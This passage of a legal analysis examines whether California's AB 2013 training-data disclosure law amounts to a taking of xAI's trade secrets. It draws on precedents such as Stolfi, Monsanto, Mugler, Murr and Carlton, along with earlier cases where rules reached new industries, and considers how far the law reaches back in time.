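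The presumption Koh stated may be less secure than it looks. The sentence in *Lucas* limits the point, at least to property whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale, and a company mostly uses a trade secret internally. The Supreme Court also said in *Horne*, its 2015 case about raisin growers, that people may expect the government to regulate their personal property but do not expect it to take the property away. xAI can make both arguments, but the judges hearing them must start from the presumption as Koh stated it.

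Koh then gave reasons specific to Oregon and to drugs:

- Congress had regulated drug labels since 1906, and several states had recently passed laws on drug-price transparency. Manufacturers should therefore have seen a "heightened possibility" of having to disclose this very type of information.
- Since 1987, Oregon's trade-secret statute had allowed the public disclosure of secrets when the public interest required it, and its public-records law had contained a similar exception since 1973.
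- Manufacturers reported their information under a law that already authorised publication, as Monsanto did after 1978. Koh called the two situations "materially indistinguishable".

She also thought that expectations would vary with the type of secret and with how governments had treated similar information. She concluded that publication would not always upset a reasonable expectation, which was enough to defeat PhRMA's facial challenge.

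PhRMA's petition suggests that Koh went further than she did. Her first reason was that a history of regulation weakens expectations, especially where other states have already required the same disclosure. But her third reason comes close to PhRMA's description. If selling in a regulated market means accepting any disclosure the law authorises, it is hard to see what a company in that market could still expect to keep secret.

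Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, but only on free speech. He agreed that PhRMA should lose on takings, and the only reason he gave was Oregon's old public-interest exception. So all three judges accepted that reason, while only two endorsed the argument about highly regulated industries.

This matters for xAI because the reason all the judges agreed on is the hardest for California to use. Hattingh notes that California's Public Resources Code exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, but that is much narrower than a general exception for the public interest. California also cannot easily use the argument about a long-regulated industry. It can still use *Stolfi*'s presumption about personal property and, if the analogy holds for software, the argument about selling under a known disclosure rule.

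#### The effect on xAI's other arguments

Koh also refused to treat publication as an automatic taking. She noted that the Supreme Court had used the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*, and she doubted that the rule on total loss of value applies to anything except land. xAI's main argument is slightly different because it relies on the right to exclude others. PhRMA had not argued that Oregon's law was a physical taking, so whether such a law is one remains open. It is barely open, though, because Koh quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision on disclosure rules in which the court said that "no one conceives of such requirements as physical takings".

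In its January motion, xAI tried to distinguish AB 2013 from the Oregon law, under which an agency decides case by case whether the public interest requires publication. AB 2013 has no such step. The difference is real, and it probably helps xAI most on the character of the government's action.

The motion also changes Koh's meaning when it quotes her on economic impact. xAI says that disclosure "entirely extinguish[es]" the value of a secret, but Koh wrote that it "may" do so where the secret is a single piece of data. She said that a secret made up of many pieces could keep much or even all of its value if the state published only some of them. A high-level summary of a dataset seems closer to that situation, although a single line naming an unusual data source could be a complete secret.

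#### What has happened since

The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Stolfi* in October 2025. PhRMA then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, which is called *PhRMA v. O'Day* there after the Oregon official who is now the defendant. The Supreme Court docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that Oregon at first waived its right to respond. xAI filed its supporting brief on 26 March 2026, and four days later the Court asked Oregon for a response.

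In June the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026) writes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that they do this in about a dozen cases a term, out of thousands of petitions, and that such a request means they are thinking about taking the case. The request does not suspend the ruling, which binds the Ninth Circuit's judges while the petition is pending.

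xAI is in an awkward position here. In its brief to the Supreme Court, it warns that the ruling puts its training data at risk along with Coca-Cola's formula. In the Ninth Circuit it would do better to say that the ruling is about drug companies, and that a chatbot developer in 2023 was nothing like one.

### Where a new industry fits

xAI's situation in early 2023 matches none of these cases exactly. It resembles Monsanto's before 1972 in that the government had made no promise and had taken no position on disclosure, but pesticides already had a long history of regulation. It resembles the tobacco companies' in that the law protected trade secrets generally, but those companies also had decades of practice behind them. The pension cases and most of *Stolfi* concern fields that the government was already supervising.

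A court would have to decide who wins when nothing specific supports or defeats the expectation. California can argue that the owner loses, because the owner is claiming the expectation and a belief with nothing to support it is merely "unilateral". This argument supports Hattingh's conclusion about xAI better than the newness of AI regulation does. On this view, xAI needed an assurance and had none, so the age of the regime doesn't matter.

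xAI can argue that the owner wins, since property is itself a reason to expect protection. A homeowner does not need a letter from the state promising not to seize the house. xAI can also ask why the judges in *Monsanto* and *Stolfi* wrote so much about the regulation of pesticides and drugs if a missing promise settles the matter. This is probably its best reading of the cases, and outside the Ninth Circuit a court might well accept it. Inside the Ninth Circuit, xAI also has to overcome the presumption that owners of personal property should be ready for regulation.

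For models released after the law, California can also argue that xAI chose to sell there on known terms, as Monsanto chose to register pesticides after 1978. xAI would cite *Horne* in reply, as PhRMA does. In *Stolfi*, Koh avoided applying *Horne* partly by stressing that companies have never had a constitutional right of access to highly regulated markets. That reasoning does not obviously cover chatbots, since a developer needs no licence to offer one.

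However, Koh also cited a much older case, *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), in which a syrup manufacturer objected to a Kansas labelling rule because it would reveal the recipe. The Supreme Court upheld the rule without requiring proof that syrup was a highly regulated industry. It said that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information of what it is that is being sold", and that secrecy about "compounds and processes" must give way to that requirement.

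If this case still governs, California only has to persuade the court that training data is information about the product. That is less obvious for a model than for syrup, because a syrup buyer eats the ingredients while a Grok user never receives the datasets. But the data affects what information a model can provide and which mistakes it makes, and AB 2013 asks only for a general account of it, which is far less than a recipe. California seems to have the stronger argument on models released since the law and on general summaries. xAI's argument improves if the state demands the names of individual sources for Grok-1.

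### Can a state defeat a claim by announcing a change?

All of these cases tie expectations to the law in some way, which makes the reasoning circular. Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence statute allowing the state to publish any trade secret whenever it likes. Everyone who develops a secret after that has notice. If notice is enough to defeat an expectation, the statute alone removes the Takings Clause's protection from new trade secrets in that state.

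The reasoning is also circular in the other direction. If courts always made states pay for publishing secrets, companies would come to expect payment, and the courts' own rulings would make that expectation reasonable. A judge who asks only what companies expect can therefore justify either result. Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged this tendency towards circularity in his separate opinion in *Lucas*, and he later wrote the Court's opinions in the two cases where it tried to address the problem.

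The first was *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). Anthony Palazzolo wanted to fill in and develop a coastal property that was mostly salt marsh. A company he controlled had bought the land before Rhode Island restricted building on such marshes, but he became the owner after the restrictions, in 1978, when the state revoked the company's charter. Rhode Island's highest court held that he could not challenge rules that already existed when he acquired the land.

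The Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule. Kennedy wrote that it would let a state put an "expiration date" on the Takings Clause, because even an extreme restriction would become immune from challenge as soon as the land changed hands. But Palazzolo did not win compensation. Part of his land was still worth about $200,000 for building, so he had not lost all of its value. The Court sent the case back for the Rhode Island courts to apply the *Penn Central* test.

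The justices in the majority disagreed about how much the earlier restriction should count under that test. Justice Antonin Scalia thought it should not count at all. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought it should be one consideration among others, because the rules in force when someone acquires property help determine what that person can reasonably expect. The Ninth Circuit adopted O'Connor's view in *Stolfi*, where it counted Oregon's old public-interest exception against the drug manufacturers.

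*Palazzolo* can be reconciled with the part of *Monsanto* about data submitted after 1978. Knowledge of the rule did defeat the claim there, but notice was only part of the reasoning. Monsanto also received something in return, and the condition had to bear a rational relation to a legitimate purpose. The argument over *Horne* matters so much because if permission to sell an ordinary product counts as a benefit from the state, almost any disclosure law becomes an exchange, and the state can get much of what *Palazzolo* denied it.

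The second case was *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). Four siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River and wanted to sell one. Local rules treated small neighbouring lots under common ownership as a single unit and did not allow a separate sale. The siblings said they had lost the whole value of one lot, while the state said they had lost a small part of the combined value of both.

Kennedy treated neither side's definition as decisive, and his opinion is the source of the limit on state authority that xAI cites. He described an objective test based on background customs and the whole legal tradition, so that neither the latest statute nor the owner's hopes can decide the answer. But he also said that an owner should take into account a reasonable restriction that existed before the purchase. The siblings lost by five votes to three. Appraisers had estimated that their land lost less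 than 10 per cent of its value.

These decisions avoid the circularity in the extreme case. The imaginary one-sentence statute would not automatically defeat later claims, because a court could find it unreasonable. But the court would then be judging the rule itself rather than what anyone expected. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in his *Murr* dissent that the state's interests now count twice, once when a court defines the property and again when it decides whether the state has taken it. He would have left the definition to ordinary state property law. That approach would suit xAI, since California's ordinary law recognises trade secrets regardless of how new the industry is.

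The circularity matters little for the information xAI developed in 2023, because California had not yet announced anything about training data. For those secrets, a court following *Murr* would consider the legal tradition as a whole, including both the long protection of trade secrets and the 1919 decision about syrup. The circularity matters more for secrets xAI developed after September 2024. Under *Palazzolo*, AB 2013 does not automatically defeat a claim over those later secrets, but under O'Connor's approach it counts against one.

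## How earlier new industries fared when rules arrived

Brewers, Airbnb hosts, e-cigarette makers and hemp sellers invested before the rules arrived and lost when they complained. Their losses fit Hattingh's claim that a young regulatory regime gives investors no reason to expect freedom from rules. But the judges and officials who turned the investors down hardly ever mentioned that the regime was young. They usually said that nobody had promised the investors anything, or that the new business belonged to an older field that governments had long regulated.

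### A lawful brewery loses most of its value

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, for $10,000 in 1877, when brewing was lawful there. Three years later Kansas voters amended the state constitution to prohibit alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and a statute enforcing the ban took effect in May 1881. Mugler kept brewing, and a court fined him. Both sides agreed the brewery was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose, so the ban had removed three-quarters of its value.

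Mugler and the owners of another brewery argued that even if Kansas could ban beer, it had to compensate people who already owned breweries. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), reasoning that a state does not take property when it forbids a harmful use, because the owner can still sell the property or use it for something lawful. It added that Kansas, by allowing breweries in the 1870s, had given no assurance "that its legislation upon that subject would remain unchanged".

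The point about assurances is almost exactly the one California needs, and it doesn't depend on an industry being new, since brewing was an ancient trade. The point about harm is less useful to California, which does not say that training on a particular dataset endangers anyone. But real danger can outweigh even an explicit assurance. The Court relied on an earlier case in which an Illinois village shut down a fertiliser company for making people ill, although the village's charter barred it from interfering with such companies.

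*Mugler* was also decided before the Court accepted, in 1922, that a regulation could be a taking without a seizure. A modern court would probably apply the *Penn Central* test to Mugler's loss. He might well lose again, since courts have refused compensation for losses of 75 per cent and more.

### Investors whom officials had encouraged

Jersey City, New Jersey, encouraged investors in short-term rentals, whereas nothing in *Mugler* suggests that Kansas had encouraged anyone to build a brewery. In 2015 the city passed the state's first ordinance legalising short-term rentals, and its mayor, Steven Fulop, publicly promoted the policy and described "sharing economy" companies such as Airbnb as the future. Gennadiy and Eugene Nekrilov bought two properties, spent $100,000 renovating them, and took on seventeen long leases to sublet to travellers. Another investor, Alan Suen, and his mother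 spent about $550,000 on renovation, furniture and other costs for two more properties.

In 2019 the city reversed its policy, limiting short-term rentals to sixty nights a year if the owner did not live on the premises and barring tenants from subletting to short-term guests. The investors said the city had invited them in and then destroyed their businesses. They also alleged that Fulop had turned against Airbnb after a disagreement over campaign donations.

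Investors in short-term rentals lost their challenge to Jersey City's restrictions in the Third Circuit's *Nekrilov v. City of Jersey City* (2022). The judges held that a general right to carry on a business is not property under the Takings Clause, so they considered only the buildings, leases and bookings. The investors could still live in the properties, rent them to long-term tenants or sell them. Their rental revenue might fall by half to two-thirds, but they had not shown that the properties had lost value.

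The district judge had found the investors' expectations a closer question, which the Third Circuit settled by distinguishing encouragement from a promise. The EPA had given Monsanto an explicit assurance, whereas Jersey City had only encouraged its investors. The 2015 ordinance also contained warnings, since it required a licence for anyone renting out more than five units and forbade rentals that disrupted a neighbourhood's residential character. Fulop had said publicly that he did not want people creating an "informal hotel", a description that fits seventeen leases fairly well.

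xAI has not pointed to any encouragement from California like this, so its claim to have relied on the state is weaker than the Nekrilovs'. On the other hand, the Nekrilovs had read (or could have read) an ordinance that told them which kinds of rental the city disliked. In early 2023 California had no training-data law that could have given xAI a similar hint.

Government encouragement on a much larger scale has also failed to secure compensation. In the early 1970s the federal government induced Allied-General to build a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. After the company had spent more than $200 million, the government stopped the project because it feared that reprocessing would help spread nuclear weapons. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit refused compensation on the ground that nobody has a right to use property in a way that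 endangers the public. This is the same reasoning about harm as in *Mugler*, and it would be hard to apply to a company that wants to keep information about its datasets secret.

### How e-cigarette makers came to be on notice

The e-cigarette makers came closest to saying what xAI now says. They told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and tobacco, that they had invested in an industry they presumed to be unregulated and that nobody had warned them. The main dates were these:

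- **Early 2007:** The first e-cigarettes reached the United States.
- **June 2009:** Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act. It covered cigarettes immediately and let the FDA extend the same rules to any other tobacco product.
- **December 2010:** A federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco products but, unless their makers claimed a medical benefit, not as drugs.
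- **Spring 2011:** The FDA announced that it planned to extend the tobacco rules.
- **April 2014:** It published a proposed rule.
- **May 2016:** It published the final rule, which took effect that August.

Under the rule, a maker needed the FDA's permission to sell any product that had not been on the market on 15 February 2007. Products that closely resembled one on sale at that date had an easier route, but hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale then. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Next move?* (2016), makers had objected that the date would effectively force them all into the most expensive kind of application, and the FDA expected costs of more than $800,000 per manufacturer in the first year.

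In *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016), the FDA replied that the makers had known for more than four years that their products "could and likely would be regulated". It cited the wording of the 2009 Tobacco Control Act and its own 2011 announcement. As proof that the industry had known which law would apply, it also cited a lawsuit that two companies had won six years earlier. The companies had sued to stop the FDA from regulating e-cigarettes as drugs, arguing that e-cigarettes were tobacco products and so came under the Tobacco Control Act.

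This is a good answer to anyone who invested after 2010, but a poor one to a company that began selling e-cigarettes in 2008, before the Tobacco Control Act was passed. The cut-off date applied to that company too, and the FDA said that Congress had set the date and that the agency had no power to change it. The FDA was also replying to public comments on a regulation, not deciding a takings claim, so its view of what counts as notice has less authority than a court's.

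In its reply, the FDA could cite a statute, a published plan and the companies' own arguments in court. Together these are strong evidence of notice and support the claim that regulation was likely. Hattingh's argument includes no evidence as specific for early 2023.

### Hemp sellers who relied on the words of a statute

Hemp companies had a federal law in their favour, which was better than having no rules. In 2018 Congress legalised hemp, defining it as cannabis with no more than 0.3 per cent delta-9 THC, the main intoxicant in marijuana. The definition did not limit other intoxicants, and companies began selling products containing delta-8 THC, which is similar. In a 2022 trademark dispute, the Ninth Circuit read the 2018 law as making delta-8 products legal, the ABA Journal reported.

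Even so, the law was less settled than the sellers needed. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2021 the Drug Enforcement Administration treated delta-8 as lawful if producers extracted it from hemp, but as an illegal drug if they synthesised it from other materials. States also had their own laws. Thomson Reuters' *The federal and state battle over intoxicating hemp products* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Maryland appeals court said intoxicating hemp products "are now and have always been illegal in Maryland". A company in that position cannot complain that the rules changed, because they never allowed what it sold.

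Wyoming passed a hemp law in 2019 that defined hemp similarly to federal law, then narrowed the definition in 2024 to exclude intoxicating products. A group of hemp businesses led by a shop called the Green Room sued. They said they had built their businesses on the federal law and the 2019 state law, and that Wyoming was "moving the goal posts in the middle of the game".

The Tenth Circuit rejected the claim in October 2025, in an opinion by Judge Harris Hartz (Cannabis Business Times, *10th Circuit Court Rules 2018 Farm Bill Does Not Preempt Wyoming Hemp THC Laws*). A summary by the legal database CaseMine attributes the result to the principle that the state may regulate personal property held for commerce. That principle is close to the presumption the Ninth Circuit applied to drug manufacturers in *Stolfi*. The Green Room announced that it would close at the end of 2025.

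The hemp businesses had a stronger claim to have relied on the law than xAI has, because a recent statute specifically permitted their product. xAI relies on general trade-secret statutes that do not mention AI or disclosure to the public. If a specific permission is not an assurance about future law, it is hard to see how a general protection against theft could be one. However, the hemp businesses were selling an intoxicant, and courts have given states wide freedom to regulate intoxicants since Mugler.

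In November 2025, Congress amended its own definition of hemp to close what critics called the hemp loophole, according to DLA Piper's *New federal restrictions on hemp and hemp-derived products* (2025). Congress gave the industry about a year to adjust, and during that time MJBizDaily's *Are state bans on hemp THC constitutional?* (2026) valued the US hemp sector at $28 billion.

### What taxi owners did and did not own

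In ride-hailing, unlike the usual case, the investors who complained were from the old industry. Chicago sold taxi companies a limited number of licences, called medallions, and regulated their fares, vehicles and drivers. Uber operated there under no rules specific to ride-hailing until 2014, when the city passed an ordinance that let ride-hailing companies set their own fares. The taxi owners said Chicago had taken their property by admitting these competitors on easier terms.

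Judge Richard Posner thought this claim was weak. In the Seventh Circuit's *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago* (2016), he wrote that a medallion gives its owner the right to operate a taxi, not to keep others from offering a different service. If old businesses could demand payment whenever a new technology undercut them, he wrote, we might still have horse-drawn buggies instead of taxis. He also quoted an earlier decision warning that statutes would become "ratchets" if legislatures could never withdraw a benefit without buying off the people who had it.

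In a companion case from Milwaukee, the city had abolished its cap on taxi permits. Reason's *Victory Over Taxi Monopolists in 7th Circuit Court of Appeals* reports that Posner gave weight to the fact that Milwaukee had always made clear it could repeal the cap.

California could use these cases to argue that xAI wants protection from competition, since xAI complains that rivals would learn where its data comes from and catch up. But Posner also wrote that the taxi owners would have had a good claim if Chicago had confiscated their medallions, and xAI says that publication confiscates a trade secret. The taxi cases help California only if a court has already decided that disclosure is not a confiscation.

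### TikTok and the search for a precedent

The closest example from the technology industry is TikTok. In April 2024, Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app to an owner not controlled by a foreign adversary or face a ban in the United States. TikTok sued, arguing among other things that the law was an unconstitutional taking of private property. In December 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim, mainly because ByteDance could sell TikTok instead of closing it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but considered only the free speech claim.

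Neither court had to decide what a foreign app company could reasonably have expected. Under one legal argument against compensation, judges would ask whether the government's aim has precedents, and then whether its method does. Protecting national security is an old aim. Import bans and orders to sell a business are old methods, and the government has long used such orders to break up monopolies. The argument also draws on *Chang v. United States* (1988), in which American engineers had lost their contracts in Libya because of US sanctions. The Federal Circuit held that relations with Libya had been deteriorating so publicly that the engineers could have foreseen the risk.

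On this view, a young industry gains nothing from never having been regulated. A new technology never has an exact regulatory precedent, so if courts insisted on one, governments could hardly regulate new technologies at all. This version of Hattingh's argument is better than the one about infancy because it is based on what the government has done elsewhere and treats newness as irrelevant, rather than as something that makes rules foreseeable.

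But the same approach could also help xAI. California's aim of informing consumers has more precedents than its method, which is compulsory publication with no exemption for trade secrets. The argument about TikTok explains the tobacco companies' victory in *Philip Morris* the same way. Governments had regulated tobacco for decades, but making companies publish their recipes was a different kind of rule. So California would still need to show that it, or other states, had made companies publish comparable information. The 1919 syrup case is probably its best example.

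### What new industries have won

None of these new industries won compensation. The closest case is *Kaiser Aetna v. United States* (1979), which involved a marina rather than a new industry. A developer turned a private pond in Hawaii into a marina and connected it to the sea, and federal officials allowed this without asking for public access. When the government later demanded free public use of the marina, the Supreme Court said the government would have to pay. The developer had invested with official consent and then lost the right to keep people out. xAI can claim a similar loss, but it can't claim that officials gave similar consent to its investment.

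New industries have done better with arguments other than takings claims. E-cigarette companies won in 2010 by persuading judges that the FDA was using the wrong statute. Harvard Law School's *Municipal prohibitions on short-term rental of property not a taking of property* (2023) notes that the Fifth Circuit, in a New Orleans case, agreed with the Third Circuit that limits on short-term rentals were not a taking. The rental owners still defeated part of the city's scheme because it discriminated against people from other states. In 2026, Ohio hemp sellers won a temporary order that stopped one county's authorities from enforcing a new state law.

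Court decisions probably make the record look worse for investors than it was. A company that gets an exemption or a long grace period from the legislature has little reason to sue, so its success does not appear in the case law. Even some of the losers got transition relief, which softened the change for people who had already invested. Jersey City honoured existing bookings until January 2021 and let tenants keep subletting until then or until their leases ended. The investors' lawyers conceded that the ordinance alone had not cancelled any formal bookings. The FDA let makers keep selling existing e-cigarettes while they prepared their applications. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Final Deeming Regulations Covers all "Tobacco Products"* lists application deadlines from August 2017 to August 2018.

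### Closing a brewery and publishing a secret

Most of these rules restricted how people could use their property, and the restrictions were reversible. Kansas eventually repealed prohibition, and a brewer who had kept the building could in principle have reopened. But if California repealed AB 2013 after xAI had published a valuable secret, the information would still be public.

This weakens the comparison with *Mugler*, where the Court stressed that the owner kept control of the brewery and could sell it. Justice Stephen Field's partial dissent is closer to xAI's complaint. The Kansas law also ordered officials to destroy the beer, bottles and glasses they found in an illegal brewery. Field thought this had "crossed the line which separates regulation from confiscation", because the state could stop the brewing without destroying the glasses. xAI could similarly argue that California could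 inform consumers under AB 2013 and still let developers redact their real secrets, as it does under SB 53. But Field was outvoted, and he was writing about due process rather than takings.

In another respect xAI is much better off than the earlier investors, because it can publish its summary and still train and sell Grok. Mugler could not brew, and the Green Room could not stay open. Courts have been unsympathetic to owners who lost far more of their business than xAI would. To benefit from the difference between publication and a ban, xAI has to persuade judges to consider the secret separately from the company that uses it. In *Nekrilov*, a court refused to do something similar with short-term rentals, treating them as one of several uses of a building.

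Grace periods also work differently for secrets than for leases. Jersey City's eighteen-month grace period let the investors use up most of their leases, so they got much of what they had paid for. AB 2013 took effect about fifteen months after the governor signed it. A developer can use that time to stay ahead of its rivals, and in a fast-moving field it may be most of a secret's useful life. But if the secret is still valuable when the period ends, the developer loses all the remaining value.

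## How quickly regulators must act, and how far back a rule may reach

A grace period covers only what happens after a law passes. Fairness to early investors also depends on how long the legislature took to pass the law and how far back the law applies. Hattingh calls California's response time reasonable but gives no standard for judging that.

It is hard to set a standard for how quickly regulators must act, because speed both helps and hurts investors. If a legislature acts within a year or two of an industry's start, companies have invested little but have also had little warning. If it waits twenty years, companies can watch bills fail and plan for the one that might pass, but they will also have built factories and signed contracts under the existing rules. Some will take the legislature's silence as consent. Courts rarely agree with them, although a long silence did help the tobacco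 companies in Massachusetts.

xAI's complaint is about haste, since it says it lost its protection within months of releasing its first model. If California had waited until 2030, xAI would have had more warning and far more to lose, and it is not obvious that xAI would have preferred that.

### The intervals in AB 2013

California Assembly member Jacqui Irwin introduced *Assembly Bill No. 2013* on 31 January 2024. According to the enacted text (California Legislature, 2024), the governor approved it on 28 September. xAI dates its first work on models to March and April 2023, so the table uses 1 April as an approximate start date.

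| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's first investment (about 1 April 2023) | Introduction of the bill (31 January 2024) | 10 months |
| Introduction of the bill | Signature (28 September 2024) | 8 months (241 days) |
| Signature | Start of the duty to publish (1 January 2026) | 15 months (460 days) |
| Earliest release date covered (1 January 2022) | Signature | 33 months (1,001 days) |
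| xAI's first release (November 2023) | Signature | About 11 months |

Sorting xAI's investments by these dates shows that its claim is not equally strong for all of them.

xAI's strongest claim is for the ten months before the bill, when it built Grok-1 and gave it a limited release. No California bill then proposed to make developers publish facts about their training data. Other signs may have warned xAI that rules of some kind were coming, but it could not have read this one.

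The claim is weaker for the eight months the bill was pending, and it weakened further as the bill advanced. The bill the California Legislature first printed was harsher in some ways than the final law. It applied to every kind of AI and required a description of each dataset, including its source or owner. By the end of April 2024, the conflict over trade secrets was public. A staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), quotes an industry coalition that was "heavily concerned" that the bill failed to protect them. The staff agreed that the required details, taken together, might let competitors infer exactly what a developer had trained on. To avoid that, they proposed asking instead for a "high-level summary of the datasets".

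This history helps California defend the law, because it suggests that "high-level" means general enough not to give a developer's data away. It also makes it hard for a developer to claim it had no notice after April 2024. The Assembly passed the bill on 20 May and the Senate on 26 August, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking record, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024). xAI released Grok-2 that August.

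Still, in the same summer California's legislature passed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill on the safety of large AI models, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the day after he signed AB 2013. A developer buying data in June 2024 could reasonably have hoped that AB 2013 would fail too, but it would have been unreasonable to ignore the bill when planning.

xAI's takings claim is weakest for what it developed after the law was signed, including whatever was new in Grok-3 and Grok-4. By then xAI knew the twelve topics and the deadline. It can still argue that nobody knew how much detail the state would demand, and that a state cannot defeat a takings claim just by announcing a rule in advance.

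xAI's investment before it had warning of the duty may also be a small part of the total. Suppose xAI spent at a constant rate on data from April 2023 until the duty began in January 2026. The ten months before the bill would account for 30 per cent of the spending. If spending instead doubled every six months, they would account for about 5 per cent. Both patterns are invented, but AI developers' budgets have grown fast enough that the second is probably closer. Spending is only a rough guide to value, though, and an unusual source that xAI found in its first summer might be worth more than anything it bought later.

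### What the 2022 date does to xAI

AB 2013 covers systems released since 1 January 2022, 33 months before the law was signed. xAI says that this date compounds the law's disregard for settled expectations. But xAI did not exist for the first 15 of those months, and it spent the next seven building models without releasing any. Because coverage depends on when a developer released a system, the law reaches back only about 11 months into xAI's history as a supplier of models, or 18 months counting from its first spending on data.

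Older companies have more reason to object. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and ChatGPT that November. A summary of a 2022 model's training data must describe even older data, which in OpenAI's case goes back to about 2018, but OpenAI did not sue.

The 2022 date narrowed the bill. The version Irwin introduced had no cut-off, so it would have applied to any AI system that Californians could use, however old. Industry groups asked the Assembly to exempt systems already in use when the law took effect. Committee staff replied that the bill was about consumer protection and that it was "not clear why" products already on the market should be exempt. But they accepted that developers might have no record of when they first and last used each dataset, and suggested a narrow exemption on that point.

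By June the bill had a more general concession. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) describes a clause that let developers of systems available before 2025 write their summaries from whatever information was reasonably available to them. The final law replaces this clause with the 2022 cut-off. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Data Transparency Bill Passed in California* (2024) reported that the legislature narrowed the bill to generative AI in August, and it probably replaced the clause then too. The final law also drops the duty to say when a developer last used a dataset.

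None of this helped xAI much. Every version would have covered Grok-1, and a 2022 cut-off exempts nothing xAI has made. The lost clause might have helped it more, because a young company in a hurry may not have kept good records.

The law may also be less retroactive than either side assumes. A developer must post its summary by 1 January 2026 "and before each time thereafter" that it makes a covered system available to Californians. This could mean that a developer need not post anything for a model it withdrew before 2026. xAI reads the law as covering every model since 2022, even if consumers no longer regularly use it, and Hattingh thinks that developers can no longer opt out for their older models. On the narrower reading, the rule is a condition on continuing to offer an old model, which is much easier to defend. xAI would still have to report on Grok-1, though, if the version it put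 online for anyone to download in March 2024 still counts as available.

### When the Supreme Court accepts a retroactive law

The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, but the Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to attach new economic burdens to old conduct. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Court described a retroactive law as one that attaches new legal consequences to events completed before the law passed. AB 2013 is a fairly mild example. It places a new duty on developers because they released a model, but it does not punish anyone for having trained one in 2023.

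The U.S. Supreme Court's *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976) concerned black lung, a disease miners get from breathing coal dust. A 1969 statute, amended in 1972, required mine operators to pay benefits to disabled miners, including some who had left the industry before the statute existed. The operators said they could not have anticipated this cost when they employed the miners. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that this might be true, but held that a law is not invalid just because it upsets settled expectations. Congress could rationally decide that companies that had profited from the miners' work should help pay for the disabilities it caused.

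Marshall would have hesitated to approve the law as a way of deterring or blaming the operators, since nobody can deter what has already happened. He added that the retroactive part of a law needs its own justification, because the reasons for the forward-looking part may not be enough. California therefore needs a separate justification for covering Grok-1 as well as Grok-4. The Assembly staff's reason, that consumers are already using the older products, is a good one only for models that more than a few people still use.

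Speed mattered more in *United States v. Carlton* (1994). A tax law of October 1986 let an estate deduct half of what it received from selling a company's shares to that company's employee share plan. That December, Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, bought $11.2 million worth of shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them to MCI's plan two days later. The sale lost about $600,000 but cut the estate's tax bill by $2.5 million. Congress had not meant to reward people for buying shares after a death, so in December 1987 it limited the deduction to shares that the dead person had owned, and backdated the change to October 1986.

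Although Carlton had relied on the plain words of a statute and had no notice of the change, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him without a dissent. Congress was correcting what it reasonably saw as a mistake. It proposed the correction within a few months and made the change reach back only slightly more than a year. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a tax law "is not a promise" and that the appeals court had been too strict in looking only at notice and reliance.

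For xAI, AB 2013 reaches back about 11 months, less than the 14 months in *Carlton* that the Court called modest. For companies with models from early 2022, it reaches back more than twice as far as the law in *Carlton* did. AB 2013 also differs in purpose, because the law in *Carlton* corrected an earlier mistake, while California had no earlier rule on training data to correct.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result in *Carlton*, suggested a firmer limit. She thought a tax would raise serious constitutional questions if it reached back beyond the year before the legislative session that passed it. California passed AB 2013 in its 2023–24 session, so her limit would fall at about the beginning of 2022, which is also how far back AB 2013 reaches. The match is probably a coincidence, and O'Connor was writing about taxes and about Congress, whose sessions usually last one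 year. If only 2024 counted as the session, the limit would fall in January 2023, which is still before xAI had done anything.

### A liability that reached back for decades

O'Connor applied her concern four years later in a case involving Eastern Enterprises. Eastern had mined coal and signed every national wage agreement with the miners' union from 1947 to 1964. It moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965 and sold its interest in the subsidiary in 1987. In 1992 Congress passed a law to rescue the miners' failing health funds. The government then assigned Eastern the premiums for more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for the company before 1966, at a likely total cost of $50 million to $100 million.

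Eastern won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), but the five justices who voted for it did not agree on why:

- O'Connor, with Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, found a regulatory taking under the *Penn Central* factors. They objected to severe retroactive liability for a few companies that could not have anticipated it, out of proportion to what those companies had done.
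- Justice Anthony Kennedy thought that the law took no specific property, so the Takings Clause did not apply. He voted for Eastern because he found such extreme retroactivity a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary laws.
- Justices Stephen Breyer, John Paul Stevens, David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with Kennedy that the Takings Clause did not apply, but thought the law fair enough to satisfy due process.

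So five justices thought the law unconstitutional, and a different group of five thought it was not a taking. Thomas, going further than the others, was willing to reconsider whether the ban on retroactive criminal laws should also cover civil ones.

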